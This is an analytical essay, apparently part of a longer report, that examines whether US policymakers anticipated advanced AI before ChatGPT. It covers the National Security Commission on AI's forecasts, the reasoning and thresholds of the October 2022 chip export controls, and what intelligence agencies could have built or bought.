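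The commission also had contrary evidence in its own footnotes. One footnote, which also appears in the final version, lists weaknesses of current machine learning, including that systems learn only narrow tasks, fail to generalise to related problems and need large amounts of labelled data. Two notes later, the commission cites the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on ordinary text without labels, yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples. Its results were uneven, so in January 2021 a cautious reader could have seen it as an exception. But the commission described GPT-3 and the weaknesses on the same page without asking whether those weaknesses would soon stop being typical.

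The commissioners had also just written that AI was difficult to forecast and that few people had foreseen the recent progress in language. If progress that large could surprise people within five years, the commissioners had good reason to give a wide range of dates for general AI, but they gave only "decades".

The commission's view was close to that of the average expert. AI100, a Stanford study in which academics periodically assess the field, judged in 2021 that machine-learning methods were "still far from producing fully general AI systems". The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed the following year also expected such systems to be decades away. The commission foresaw less than Gwern Branwen did in his 2020 essay, and less than the outsiders who were projecting the growth of training compute.

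At least one commissioner, Matheny, knew the case for shorter timelines, because he had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI. But the fifteen members worked by consensus, and people with quite different expectations could all agree to the phrase "decades away".

The main factor missing from the commission's forecast was the growing need for computing power, which the commission had also noticed. Schmidt and Work wrote that this need was "soaring" at the cutting edge, and worried that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the biggest breakthroughs. They treated this as a problem of access, and proposed that the government provide computing power to researchers who couldn't pay for it. They did not ask what the companies that could pay would gain, a question Kaplan and colleagues had partly answered a year earlier.

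### The other forecasts

The table sets the commission's main expectations against the evidence it cited in the January draft and what has happened since.

| Expectation | Cited evidence | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on East Asian chip factories will endanger the United States | A public report written for Congress | The dependence was real and became central to AI policy |
| China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade | A news company's ranking of countries | Close competition, but no overtaking by early 2025 |
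| Government is behind industry in most kinds of AI | None | Correct |
| AI progress will not slow down | Investment and research spending | Correct |
| The next decade's research will centre on hybrid methods, new ways of learning and human-machine teams | Academic papers and an expert debate | Larger models trained on more data drove much of the progress |
| Breakthroughs in general AI are decades away | None | Much too slow for the broad skills that the draft itself describes |

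The commission was strongest on chips. Schmidt and Work pointed out that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. They asked for about $35 billion to revive American production, and the chapter on microelectronics set a goal of staying at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries. The draft's evidence is an October 2020 Congressional Research Service report, which quoted an Air Force paper's estimate that Taiwan, China and South Korea would soon have 90 percent of high-volume, leading-edge production. The warning was important, but it concerned the location of factories, which trade analysts already knew. In July 2022 Congress approved about $39 billion for chip manufacturing. By then a shortage had also disrupted car production, so the commission's argument was only one of several reasons for the decision.

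The forecast about China is harder to score because the draft does not define "AI superpower". The footnote for the claim that China was already a peer in some areas cites an essay that Schmidt had co-written. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded after the commission closed, judged in its *AGI Memo* that the United States led "for now" in the performance of frontier models. The ten years covered by the commission's forecast run until 2031. The commission was clearly right that the two countries would compete hard, but by 2021 that took little foresight, since China had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030.

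The commission probably did know more than outsiders about the government itself. "The government lags behind the commercial state of the art in most AI categories," the commissioners wrote. They included basic business automation among these categories and gave no footnote. Staff on loan from agencies and the many briefings would have shown them how far behind the agencies were, while outsiders could only have inferred this from contracts and complaints.

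This is also some of the best evidence in the report on whether the government had a secret lead. The commission received classified briefings, and its members, who included a former head of the intelligence agencies' research funder, concluded that government was behind. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and a public document could not have described a secret system that was ahead. Even so, an explicit statement that the government lagged is stronger evidence than silence would have been.

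Public evidence was enough to support what the draft's introduction and technical overview correctly forecast about chips, China and continued progress. The footnotes there cite research papers, think-tank reports, news stories and public government documents. A public report can't cite classified facts, so secret briefings may still have made the commissioners more confident.

### How AI would reach the public

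The commission did not foresee how soon a general chatbot would reach the public. It came closest in a passage on cooperation between people and machines, which mentioned research on systems that could summarise complex material and "engage through human-like conversation". It gave no date and placed this among the research frontiers of the coming decade. The commissioners gave real-time translation for obscure languages as their example of what better language understanding might bring.

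The commission expected AI to spread slowly through institutions. "Trying to employ AI is a slog even after the science is settled," it wrote, because organisations have to prepare their data, adapt old equipment and persuade reluctant staff. That was sound advice for the Defense Department, which the commission wanted to be "AI-ready" by 2025. ChatGPT required none of this work, because anyone with a web browser could type a question and OpenAI didn't need to connect the model to the user's data or equipment.

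Informed outsiders were also surprised by how many people used ChatGPT, so it would be unfair to blame the commission for missing that. The product itself was easier to foresee, and Daniel Kokotajlo included it in the scenario he published five months after the final report. Unlike the commissioners, he had no classified briefings and no colleagues running Google's or Amazon's cloud businesses. But he wrote down what he expected year by year, while the commission wrote recommendations that would remain useful whether progress was fast or slow.

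### Early warning or summary of public research

People who regard the report as an early warning can point to its timing and urgency. The commission's leaders reacted to GPT-3 within months, when most politicians had probably never heard of it. Work said at the public vote in March 2021 that this was not the time for "incremental toggles" to research budgets, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). The commission asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research and expected the wider costs to reach hundreds of billions. Congress had put some of its interim advice into law before the final report came out.

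The footnotes support a less flattering view, in which industry leaders and national security experts summarised public research that they and their colleagues already knew. The draft cites the commission's own chair, and it repeatedly cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded. One of those citations is a 2020 paper on automated cyberattacks whose lead author, Ben Buchanan, soon became a White House adviser. Several people whom later accounts credit with early insight were therefore reading and citing one another in public before they entered government.

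The forecasts fit this second view better. A diligent reader could have assembled nearly all of their content in 2021, and on general AI they lag behind what the boldest outsiders were writing. The recommendations are better evidence of early warning, because the commission told Congress to spend large sums on a technology that most voters had not yet noticed. But the commission's openness reduced any information advantage it might have had. It held five public meetings with about 15 hours of streamed discussion and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment, so outsiders could read much of its thinking before the government had decided how to respond.

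Congress was slow to provide the research money the commission recommended. In 2024 the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* was still asking for emergency funds to "fill the gap" between actual spending and the recommended level. A government that fully believed the 2021 warning would presumably have funded more of the research by then. At least on research funding, the report is much better evidence of what an advisory body anticipated than of what the government as a whole anticipated.

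### What its people said after ChatGPT

The commission's former members and staff later changed their expectations, though a public account of what they had missed is harder to find. In September 2024 Bajraktari published an article in *Foreign Policy* titled "The Artificial General Intelligence Presidency Is Coming", a headline that is hard to reconcile with the view that breakthroughs were decades away. Four months later SCSP urged the United States to win what it called an "intense" competition with China to build AGI.

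The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a separate body that also reports to Congress, moved in the same direction in November 2024, when it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the commission's top recommendation. In less than four years, general AI had gone from a distant research goal to the top of a congressional advisory body's list. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been public for well over a year by then, so none of these statements counts as anticipation.

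Horvitz had changed his position sooner. In March 2023 he and other Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of AGI. They had tested the model while OpenAI was still developing it. Horvitz got this early access through Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, after the commission had closed in October 2021.

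## The October 2022 chip export controls

On 7 October 2022, 54 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration barred American companies from selling their most powerful AI chips to China, along with much of the equipment China would need to make such chips itself. These controls are the strongest evidence of government foresight before ChatGPT. Unlike the advice of the National Security Commission on AI, they were binding. They cost American companies money and risked retaliation from Beijing, and some of the officials behind them say they acted because they expected AI to become far more powerful.

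### What the rule banned

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls what American companies may export, issued the rule. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) requires sellers to get a licence but sets a "presumption of denial" for most applications, so the requirement works as a ban. The rule also covers chips that foreign factories make with American software or machinery, which in practice means nearly every advanced chip.

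*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published that same month by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes four connected restrictions. The controls cut off Chinese buyers from the best AI chips and stopped Chinese designers from having comparable chips made abroad. They also cut off Chinese factories from American machines for making advanced chips, and Chinese toolmakers from the American parts needed to build such machines.

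The government had tried narrower measures before. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university kept building leading supercomputers with banned processors it obtained through shell companies. By 2022 officials had given up trying to separate military buyers from commercial ones, so the new rule applied to everyone in China, even an American company running a data centre there.

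The chip ban began in late August, before the October controls, when the Commerce Department sent letters to Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI chips, restricting sales of their best products. This was the government's first dated action, and it came about three months before ChatGPT's release. Nvidia told investors that it could lose up to $400 million in sales (McGregor, 2022, *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*). The controls surprised the company, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

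### The threshold and the A100

Nvidia made about 95 percent of the AI chips sold in China, according to an estimate cited by CSIS. Its main product for data centres was the A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU). A GPU does many simple calculations at once, which suits training AI models because training consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers.

The rule restricts a chip that reaches two limits at once. The first concerns processing performance:

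bits per operation × trillions of operations per second ≥ 4,800

The number of bits determines how precisely the chip represents each number. A chip can do more operations per second when each uses fewer bits, so multiplying the two puts fast, rough arithmetic and slow, precise arithmetic on one scale. The highest score at any precision counts. The speeds that NVIDIA (2021) gives in its data sheet for the A100 produce these scores:

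| Precision | Trillions of operations per second | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 624 | 4,992 |
| 16 bits | 312 | 4,992 |
| 64 bits | 19.5 | 1,248 |

The A100 exceeds the limit by 4 percent, but only because of its low-precision arithmetic, which developers use for AI. At 64-bit precision, which much scientific simulation requires, it reaches about a quarter of the limit.

The second limit is a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second between the chip and other chips, which the A100 exactly reaches. Transfer rates matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, and slow connections delay the work. A single A100 running constantly at its top 16-bit speed would need about 30 years to do the roughly 3 × 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3. CSIS concluded that the White House had included the transfer rate to single out chips for data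 centres that train and run large AI models. China could still buy powerful chips that work alone, such as those in video game consoles.

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a chip under the second limit. Lee (2022), in *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, reported in early November that the new A800 transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second. An analyst told Lee that it looked like a repackaged A100. Since the rule restricted only chips that reached both limits, the A800's processing score made no difference. Nvidia also said that nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit, which mattered because the rule also covered chips that a user could speed up later.

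A year later the bureau dropped the limit on transfer rate and added one on performance density, which is a chip's processing performance relative to its area. According to Export Compliance Daily, the bureau explained that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI. Analysts still disagree about whether the controls have slowed China's AI industry.

### The officials behind it

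The fullest account of how the policy came about is WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, an August 2025 article based on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts. It traces much of the policy to four people who had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown think tank: Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny, who founded CSET in 2019. All four went on to work on AI policy in the Biden White House.

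They had published much of their thinking in 2020. In February Chhabra and his co-authors recommended that the United States and its allies coordinate the terms on which they sold leading AI chips to China. In April Khan and a co-author argued for controls on chipmaking equipment. Buchanan wrote in August that computing power was a key input to AI, and that the United States was probably running out of time to restrict China's access to it. He made a similar case to a wider readership that summer in "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong", a *Foreign Affairs* article urging policymakers to concentrate on computing power instead of data.

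One former official told WIRED that work on the equipment controls began during Biden's presidential transition. The group became more ambitious once in government. Khan's 2020 proposal would have kept China dependent on democracies for the best chips, so it assumed democracies would keep selling them. During 2021, some officials decided that dependence was no longer enough and that the United States should cut off the chips as well.

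Buchanan is therefore only partly right that the group had worked out the theory long before. The argument that computing power mattered was in print by 2020, but these papers did not propose the ban that followed. The group may have gone further because of the language models that came out in 2020 and 2021, new reports about Chinese weapons, or simply the chance to make policy instead of recommending it, but the published accounts don't establish which.

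The group then had to persuade the rest of the government. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a colleague once congratulated "Professor Buchanan" on his theory and reminded him that the meeting was about practice. In spring 2022, Alan Estevez became the Commerce Department's top export control official. Chhabra and Matheny told him over breakfast that they were planning something big and would need his help. Estevez recalls that the White House wanted to restrict more products, while his department, which also promotes American business, wanted a narrower list. He told WIRED that the two sides often argued about how to constrain China, but not about whether to do so.

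In *Jake Sullivan*, a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, the former national security adviser listed four things that had held the controls back: the risk of Chinese retaliation, the wish to bring allies and companies along, disagreement within the government, and a belief that the ban should not cover ordinary commercial technology. The administration had asked Japan and the Netherlands, which also make essential chipmaking equipment, to adopt similar restrictions. When they did not agree quickly, it went ahead alone, knowing that Japanese and Dutch companies could take business from American ones. Both governments joined in January 2023.

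Sullivan announced the change of approach three weeks before the rule. For years American officials had been content to keep China one or two generations behind in chips. In a speech on 16 September 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he said of certain foundational technologies that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also named computing, including AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most over the coming decade, and credited advances in hardware, algorithms and large datasets with new discoveries in nearly every scientific field. The speech is useful evidence because he gave it publicly before ChatGPT was released. But he was judging which technologies were important, and did not forecast what AI would be able to do by any particular date.

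### Where the conviction came from

Buchanan says he became interested in AI around 2014 or 2015 without knowing where it would lead. He told ChinaTalk that the turning point came between 2018 and 2020, as researchers established the scaling laws. The paper by Kaplan and colleagues put "real math" behind an intuition that a few people already had. Together with GPT-3, it convinced him and others who were about to join the administration.

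Both were public, and Gwern Branwen drew a similar conclusion from them in the same year. Buchanan mentions no secret report or private demonstration in this part of his account, though he might not be free to mention one. He would have had little need of one. He published his argument before he entered the White House, so we know what he thought in 2020 without relying on his memory.

He is also right that he could not have proved these ideas in 2021. The scaling laws did not establish that better prediction of text would produce skills of military or economic value, or that the trend would continue long enough to matter. The group had to judge both questions for itself. An official who had read the same papers could reasonably have found the ideas too uncertain to justify a quarrel with China and with one of America's most valuable companies.

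Buchanan makes the fairly limited claim that by 2021 one could reasonably infer that AI would affect cyber operations and competition with China, and that it would keep improving with more computing power. He does not claim to have foreseen a chatbot with a mass audience. He is proud that the government took some of its biggest steps "before the whole world woke up", but acting before the general public took notice would not require him to have known more than other close readers of the research.

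### Weapons, surveillance and AGI

The official reasons for the controls had little to do with general AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles, military planning and the surveillance of Chinese citizens in the rule. It mentioned AI several times, as a means of speeding up military decisions, running autonomous systems and processing surveillance data. It also noted China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, but did not mention language models in explaining the controls.

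Concern about weapons predated the controls. In April 2021 the bureau put seven Chinese organisations, including the chip designer Phytium, on its trade blacklist for supporting the Chinese military. In the 2022 rule, it said that computing facilities like theirs helped to design hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons. Some former officials told WIRED that such worries, which were not directly related to AI, were their main reason for supporting the controls.

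Other supporters of the rule gave different reasons and expected quite different things from AI. Some said they had AGI in mind. Some were more worried about particular uses, such as propaganda, automated hacking and the design of biological weapons. Some thought a powerful AI system might help to build a better one, so a country with a small lead could end up far ahead.

The evidence for the AGI motive is weaker than the evidence for the weapons motive because it comes from interviews given in 2025, and by then AGI was commonly discussed in Washington. A former official who had several worries in 2022 might now best remember the one that looks most farsighted. Several of those involved also have a professional interest in the subject. Chhabra now leads national security policy at Anthropic, an AI developer, and Buchanan disclosed to ChinaTalk that he advises Anthropic and other companies.

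Official reasons are also imperfect evidence, because officials who expected AGI would have had good cause to leave it out of a regulation. Export control law concerns weapons and national security, and a department that doubted the plan would have been easier to persuade with an existing supercomputer than with a hypothetical machine. Buchanan says that the administration justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons, code-breaking and other uses of the chips before it considered very powerful AI, and that this justification was entirely true. He adds that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies."

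This is a persuasive defence of the policy, but it makes the policy less useful as evidence of foresight. If the controls were sensible whether or not AI became very powerful, an official could support them without expecting that it would. Estevez, for example, told WIRED that military planners would still prefer an adversary with worse technology whether or not a turning point in AI was coming.

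Heuer's exercise of imagining the opposite outcome leads to the same conclusion. If language models had stalled in 2022, few people would now call the controls an absurd bet on AI, because supporters could still have defended them as a restriction on weapons research. A record of an official basing the whole case for the controls on AGI would be much stronger evidence of what that official believed, because the official would have looked foolish if progress had stalled.

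### What the choice of chips reveals

The technical limits are better evidence of what officials expected, because officials had to decide which chips to ban. Together, the two limits best fit the training of large AI models, which requires both enormous amounts of low-precision arithmetic and fast connections between chips. Nuclear simulations also need fast connections, but they rely heavily on 64-bit arithmetic. Facial recognition in surveillance video can use low-precision arithmetic, but it doesn't need thousands of closely connected chips to run.

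The bureau could also have used a different measure, as it did elsewhere in the same rule, where it defined a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. If it had judged individual chips by their 64-bit performance alone, the A100 would have been far below a limit of 4,800. Instead it chose a measure that counts AI arithmetic in full. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), described the chips the bureau had restricted that summer as "essential for highly capable artificial intelligence applications".

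The limits also did not cover older chips. Nvidia's previous data centre chip, the V100, had a transfer rate of 300 gigabytes per second, according to slides from ALCF (2021), an American government supercomputing centre, so China could still buy it. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on V100s. Officials were therefore restricting the chips that developers would want for larger models, rather than trying to stop China from building another GPT-3. This makes most sense if they expected larger models to be worth having.

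A sceptic can explain much of this without assuming that officials expected major AI advances. The A100 was the leading chip for scientific computing as well as for AI, so officials who wanted to ban the best chip for any reason might have drawn a line just below it. It is also hard to distinguish a supercomputer for weapons design from one for training AI. About 5,100 A100s would meet the rule's definition of a supercomputer, and at top 16-bit speed they could do all the arithmetic for GPT-3's training in about two days. A rule meant only to keep such a machine from nuclear weapons designers would therefore have blocked a large AI developer as well.

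Concern about weapons laboratories explains the supercomputer part of the rule better than the chip part. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the supercomputer provision to bring in five extra licence applications a year and the chip restrictions to bring in 1,600. If officials had been concerned only with weapons laboratories, the chip restrictions would have affected a great many unrelated buyers. One reason to accept this is that shell companies had defeated the 2015 ban. But that doesn't explain the rule's use of low-precision arithmetic. The simplest explanation is that officials expected large-scale AI training to become important.

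This expectation was not specific to language models. The rule's technical notes do list "text processors" beside vision processors and "artificial neurons" beside components that calculate with light, but these lists seem designed to cover every kind of chip anyone might build. An official who expected the breakthrough to come from models that control drones would have had reason to set the same limits.

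The A800 suggests that officials understood large-scale training about as well as a good outside analyst did. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that the transfer-rate criterion "didn't make sense", and Buchanan says that officials should have used the 2023 measure from the start. People with detailed private knowledge of how laboratories trained their largest models might have realised that developers could manage with somewhat slower connections. But the mistake was reasonable, since the analyst who spoke to Lee also thought that the lower rate was a clear downgrade for a data centre using thousands of chips.

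### The Situation Room exercise

One report suggests that the White House was considering AGI in the same year. According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* (January 2026), Sullivan organised a planning exercise in 2022 on how an AI race between the United States and China might develop. Officials from several agencies considered trade wars, real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI, and discussed how the government would respond. The details and results are classified.

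If the exercise took place before ChatGPT's release, it would show that senior officials took AGI seriously enough to spend time on it when few politicians did. But The Verge gives only the year, and Sullivan said that the scenarios had assumed the export controls would continue, which suggests that the controls were already in place. The exercise may therefore have taken place after 7 October, possibly as late as December, when ChatGPT was already famous.

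An early date would not make the exercise a forecast, because governments also rehearse events they think unlikely when being unprepared could be disastrous. In the autumn of 2022, Sullivan's staff also rehearsed the response to a Russian nuclear attack in Ukraine, which did not happen. To count as anticipation, the AI exercise would need to have produced some judgment about how likely AGI was and when it might arrive. Any such judgment is still secret. The secrecy reveals little, since a plan for war with China would be classified whatever its assumptions about AI.

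### Acting early on public knowledge

The controls do well on three of the tests for anticipation because they have a firm date, they were costly, and their limits on chips reflect a fairly specific expectation about large-scale training. They do badly on the fourth because people, including some of those behind the controls, had already argued in print that computing power was important.

The government nevertheless acted early on that case. Even Daniel Kokotajlo's bold scenario had placed export controls in 2024. Nvidia knew more than almost anyone about the demand for its chips and still did not anticipate the ban. Outsiders who understood the technology as well as Buchanan did had no power to restrict exports and no reliable way of knowing that officials were about to do so.

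The group also deserves credit for choosing this issue in advance and spending more than a year pushing it through a reluctant bureaucracy. Matheny asked at the time how many similar opportunities the group might be missing. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that they later did something comparable for biology equipment, but he knows of nothing else on the scale of chips.

Classified information played little visible part in the controls. The rule quotes the public version of the April 2021 intelligence threat assessment, and the quoted passage is about China's growing nuclear arsenal. Secret reports on Chinese weapons may well have made the case more urgent for some officials. On technology, though, Sullivan thinks the government pays too much attention to classified information and too little to unclassified information. He told ChinaTalk that unclassified information is "where you really find out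 what the hell is going on".

Private knowledge from companies is harder to rule out. Sullivan recalled that senior people from AI laboratories would come in and describe what their systems could do, where the work was heading and what worried them. Such a briefing in the summer of 2022 could have covered GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training by then. But Sullivan was describing all four of his years in office and gave no dates. In their accounts, none of the participants attributes the decision to restrict the chips to a laboratory briefing.

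## What US intelligence agencies had before ChatGPT

The officials behind the chip controls trace their view of AI to published research, but they were a handful of people, mostly at the White House. The United States also has 18 intelligence agencies, which have their own research staff and largely secret budgets. One of them could in principle have built a better language model than OpenAI's, or written a better forecast, and shown it to very few people.

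### Sable Spear

In May 2024 the Associated Press reported that American intelligence had used generative AI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT (Bajak, 2024, *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*). Generative AI models, which include language models, produce text, images or other content on request. The operation, Sable Spear, searched for people and companies involved in Chinese fentanyl trafficking. According to the article, the contractor, a Silicon Valley firm named Rhombus Power, identified twice as many suspicious companies and 400 percent more people than human analysts had alone. Officials had publicised those results at the time. The article's new detail was that Rhombus had also used generative AI to summarise the evidence for possible criminal cases.

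The figures come from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which ran the project. Brian Drake, then the agency's director of AI, presented them at a conference in August 2019, according to Defense One's *Military Scientists Harness AI To Fight Synthetic Opioids* (2019). He added a third, a 900 percent increase in illicit activities identified. Craig Dudley, the DIA manager to whom Drake had proposed the project, repeats all three in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2021). The increases amount to two, five and ten times as many, but Drake gave no starting counts, so "400 percent more people" could mean 50 instead of 10 or 50,000 instead of 10,000. Dudley also reports that his analysts judged some of the results to be false positives. Both men were describing their own project, which won an agency award that December.

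The software took in 43 million websites, eight million cargo receipts, a billion satellite images and about 20 other sources, none of them secret. It extracted phone numbers, addresses and business records and looked for connections. For example, a supplier was probably hiding something if satellite images showed an empty field at its address, and one network probably ran several websites if they shared the same peculiar code. A "criminality index" then ranked suspects by the number and variety of their apparent offences. Drake called the method "massive correlational analysis". *Defense Intelligence Agency uses artificial intelligence to confront opioid crisis* (Van Dam, 2019), the agency's own news story, described a data analytics tool that used machine learning.

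Neither 2019 article mentions generated text. Dudley writes of "charge sheets" that software could assemble for prosecutors. These may be the summaries in the AP report, but a program can fill in a charge sheet without a language model. Bajak does not name the model Rhombus used. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, so a contractor could have downloaded a language model that year.

Even if the AP account is accurate, it shows only that an agency used a tool early. Anticipating frontier AI would have meant expecting such tools to become far more capable. Dudley told the DIA's director that Sable Spear was "the future of our business", and he thought similar software could track missile deployments and foreign intelligence officers in near real time. But he was predicting better matching of more data, which could have come true even if language models had never improved. The DIA was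 not ahead of industry either. It hired a start-up, and it borrowed two data scientists from a sister agency because its analysts expected to struggle with the language of AI.

Bajak also reports that Rhombus later used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, with 80 percent certainty, four months in advance. That forecast was about a war and gave no information about where AI was heading. Without a list of the company's other forecasts, readers can't check whether events it called 80 percent likely happened about 80 percent of the time.

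### "Fast follower"

The agencies' other known uses of AI were also specialised. Nextgov's *3 Ways Intelligence Agencies Are Using AI* (2018) described how the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, used AI to help its linguists. Commercial tools did not work well enough on the complex languages and poor recordings the NSA handles, so the agency had adapted its own process. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency used AI to sort satellite images. An agency might well be ahead of everyone else in work like this, because few companies have the same data or need.

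The agencies planned to buy more general technology. One short-term aim of their joint AI strategy of January 2019 was to adopt commercial and open-source "narrow AI" (systems for specific tasks), according to C4ISRNET's *How the intel community could use machines and AI* (2019). In the strategy, they also warned that outside trends threatened to erode abilities that had once been theirs alone.

In July 2021, a year after GPT-3 appeared, Neal Higgins, a senior CIA official for digital innovation, said that the government had led in several earlier technologies but needed to be a "fast follower" of industry in AI. He was speaking at a public event, where an NSA official also said of AI, "We are still young in this as an enterprise" (The Washington Times, 2021). Both statements came 16 months before ChatGPT, so hindsight cannot have influenced them. The officials could have been hiding a secret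 lead, although they could have done that by saying less.

### What a secret model would have cost

The suspicion that an agency had a secret frontier model doesn't depend on what officials said in public, so it is worth checking whether an agency could have afforded one. The main cost of training is time on chips. Training GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10^23 operations, and Nvidia's A100 chip can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose that they reach 40 percent of that speed:

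3.15 × 10^23 ÷ (0.4 × 3.12 × 10^14) ≈ 2.5 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 700,000 hours

At a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, that comes to between $1 million and $2 million. A thousand chips would finish in about a month. BLOOM, a model of almost the same size, suggests that the estimate is roughly right. An international group of researchers trained it on a French public supercomputer in 2022. It took about 1.1 million A100 hours, more than estimated, partly because the group used more text.

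OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, but Epoch AI and others estimate it at about 2 × 10^25 operations, more than 60 times as much as GPT-3. The same method gives these results:

| Model | Operations | A100 hours | Cost of chip time | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 0.7 million | $1–2 million | 3 days |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 × 10^25 | 45 million | $67–134 million | 6 months |

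These sums cover only the final training run. A developer also pays for staff, smaller experiments and failed runs, which could multiply the total several times. An agency that began before the A100 came out in 2020 would have needed more than twice as many hours on the older V100. But the higher figure for GPT-4 is only about 0.15 percent of the roughly $90 billion the United States spent on intelligence in 2022. An agency with the support of its director and a few members of Congress could have obtained the money.

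### What would have been hard to hide

A secret project to train a model of GPT-3's size would not have been noticeable from its chip purchases or electricity use. A thousand A100s fit in one room and draw about a megawatt, including cooling and other equipment. A GPT-4-sized project would have been easier to notice, because training the model in two and a half months would take 25,000 chips, which would cost at least $250 million and draw perhaps 25 megawatts. But Nvidia's data centre business sold more than $10 billion of products in the year to January 2022, so an order of that size could have gone unnoticed in the total, though some Nvidia staff would have known about it. The NSA already had a data centre in Utah with a 65-megawatt power supply.

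Later events suggest that large chip purchases leak. In May 2026, current and former officials told reporters about a secret $9 billion request for chips and data centres for the spy agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). But that request was many times the cost of training GPT-4, and a smaller order in 2021 might have stayed secret.

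Finding people for a secret project would have been a bigger problem. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, and OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4 has more than 200. Few people had trained models this large, and many AI researchers in America were foreign citizens, who ordinarily cannot get a security clearance. Those who joined would also have had to stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists no longer published on nuclear fission and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. Between 2019 and 2022 the best-known language model researchers kept publishing or moved openly from one company to another.

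This argument is weaker for researchers whom nobody was watching. The NSA employs many mathematicians who have never published, and it has kept leads in cryptography secret for years. A few dozen capable people could probably have copied GPT-3 from OpenAI's paper, as several organisations did in public. But to get ahead of OpenAI and Google, they would have needed to solve new problems without the people who had solved the previous ones.

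Data would have been less of an obstacle. Two executives of the contractor Kingfisher Systems argued in a guest essay for the Lexington Institute, *Intelligence Community Search For A Large Language Model Poses Unique Challenges*, that the government could easily pay for its own model but would struggle to find enough data and talent. They calculated that matching the training text of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, would take about 800 million news articles. Kingfisher was offering to supply the articles, so it had an interest in making them seem necessary. OpenAI had built most of GPT-3's training set from web pages, which an agency could have collected too.

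### What the agencies bought

After ChatGPT came out, the agencies seemed to have fallen behind and turned to commercial models. In September 2023 the CIA was preparing a ChatGPT-style tool to help analysts search public information, according to Bloomberg Law's *CIA Builds Artificial Intelligence Tool in Rivalry With China* (2023). By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using a CIA tool called Osiris, apparently the same one. Osiris writes summaries with notes on its sources and answers follow-up questions, but it works only with unclassified material. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer, told Bajak that it ran on several companies' models. The CIA was trying all the major models without committing to any, partly because they kept overtaking one another.

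Other officials also talked about getting models from outside their agencies. Tim McKinnon, who managed an intelligence research project on the flaws of language models, told The Japan Times (2024) that the agencies wanted to use the models "out there" but faced many unknowns. In December 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency asked companies to propose a new kind of generative model that could answer questions about satellite and ground images. Its director of innovation complained that existing models did not understand basic geography. The agency evidently had no such model, even in the field where it had the most data and the strongest reason to build one.

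The agencies also lacked a commercial model that they could use with their most secret files. On 7 May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had put GPT-4 on a top-secret government network with no connection to the internet. Manson (2024) reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* that about 10,000 people could in theory use it, once the agencies had tested and approved it. The model could read files but not learn from them, so that one user's secrets would not reach another. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said that no major language model had run in such isolation before. There may have been models he didn't know about, but his customers were the people most likely to have corrected him if he was wrong.

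Microsoft may have given intelligence officials a different kind of early knowledge. Chappell said the work had taken 18 months and begun in 2022, which puts the start at around November, the month of ChatGPT's release. Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner, and OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4. If Microsoft told the officials what was coming, they were briefly ahead of the public and of every outsider without a source in either company. The agencies would have learned the company's secret as prospective customers, though Manson does not say whether any of them had asked for the system by then.

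### How much the purchases prove

This does not prove that the agencies had nothing better. An agency with an exceptional model would have restricted it to a small group, as Britain restricted the results of its wartime codebreaking, and would still have needed ordinary software for thousands of other analysts. Osiris is therefore weak evidence about what a secret programme might have had. Mulchandani would not tell Bajak whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything important on classified networks.

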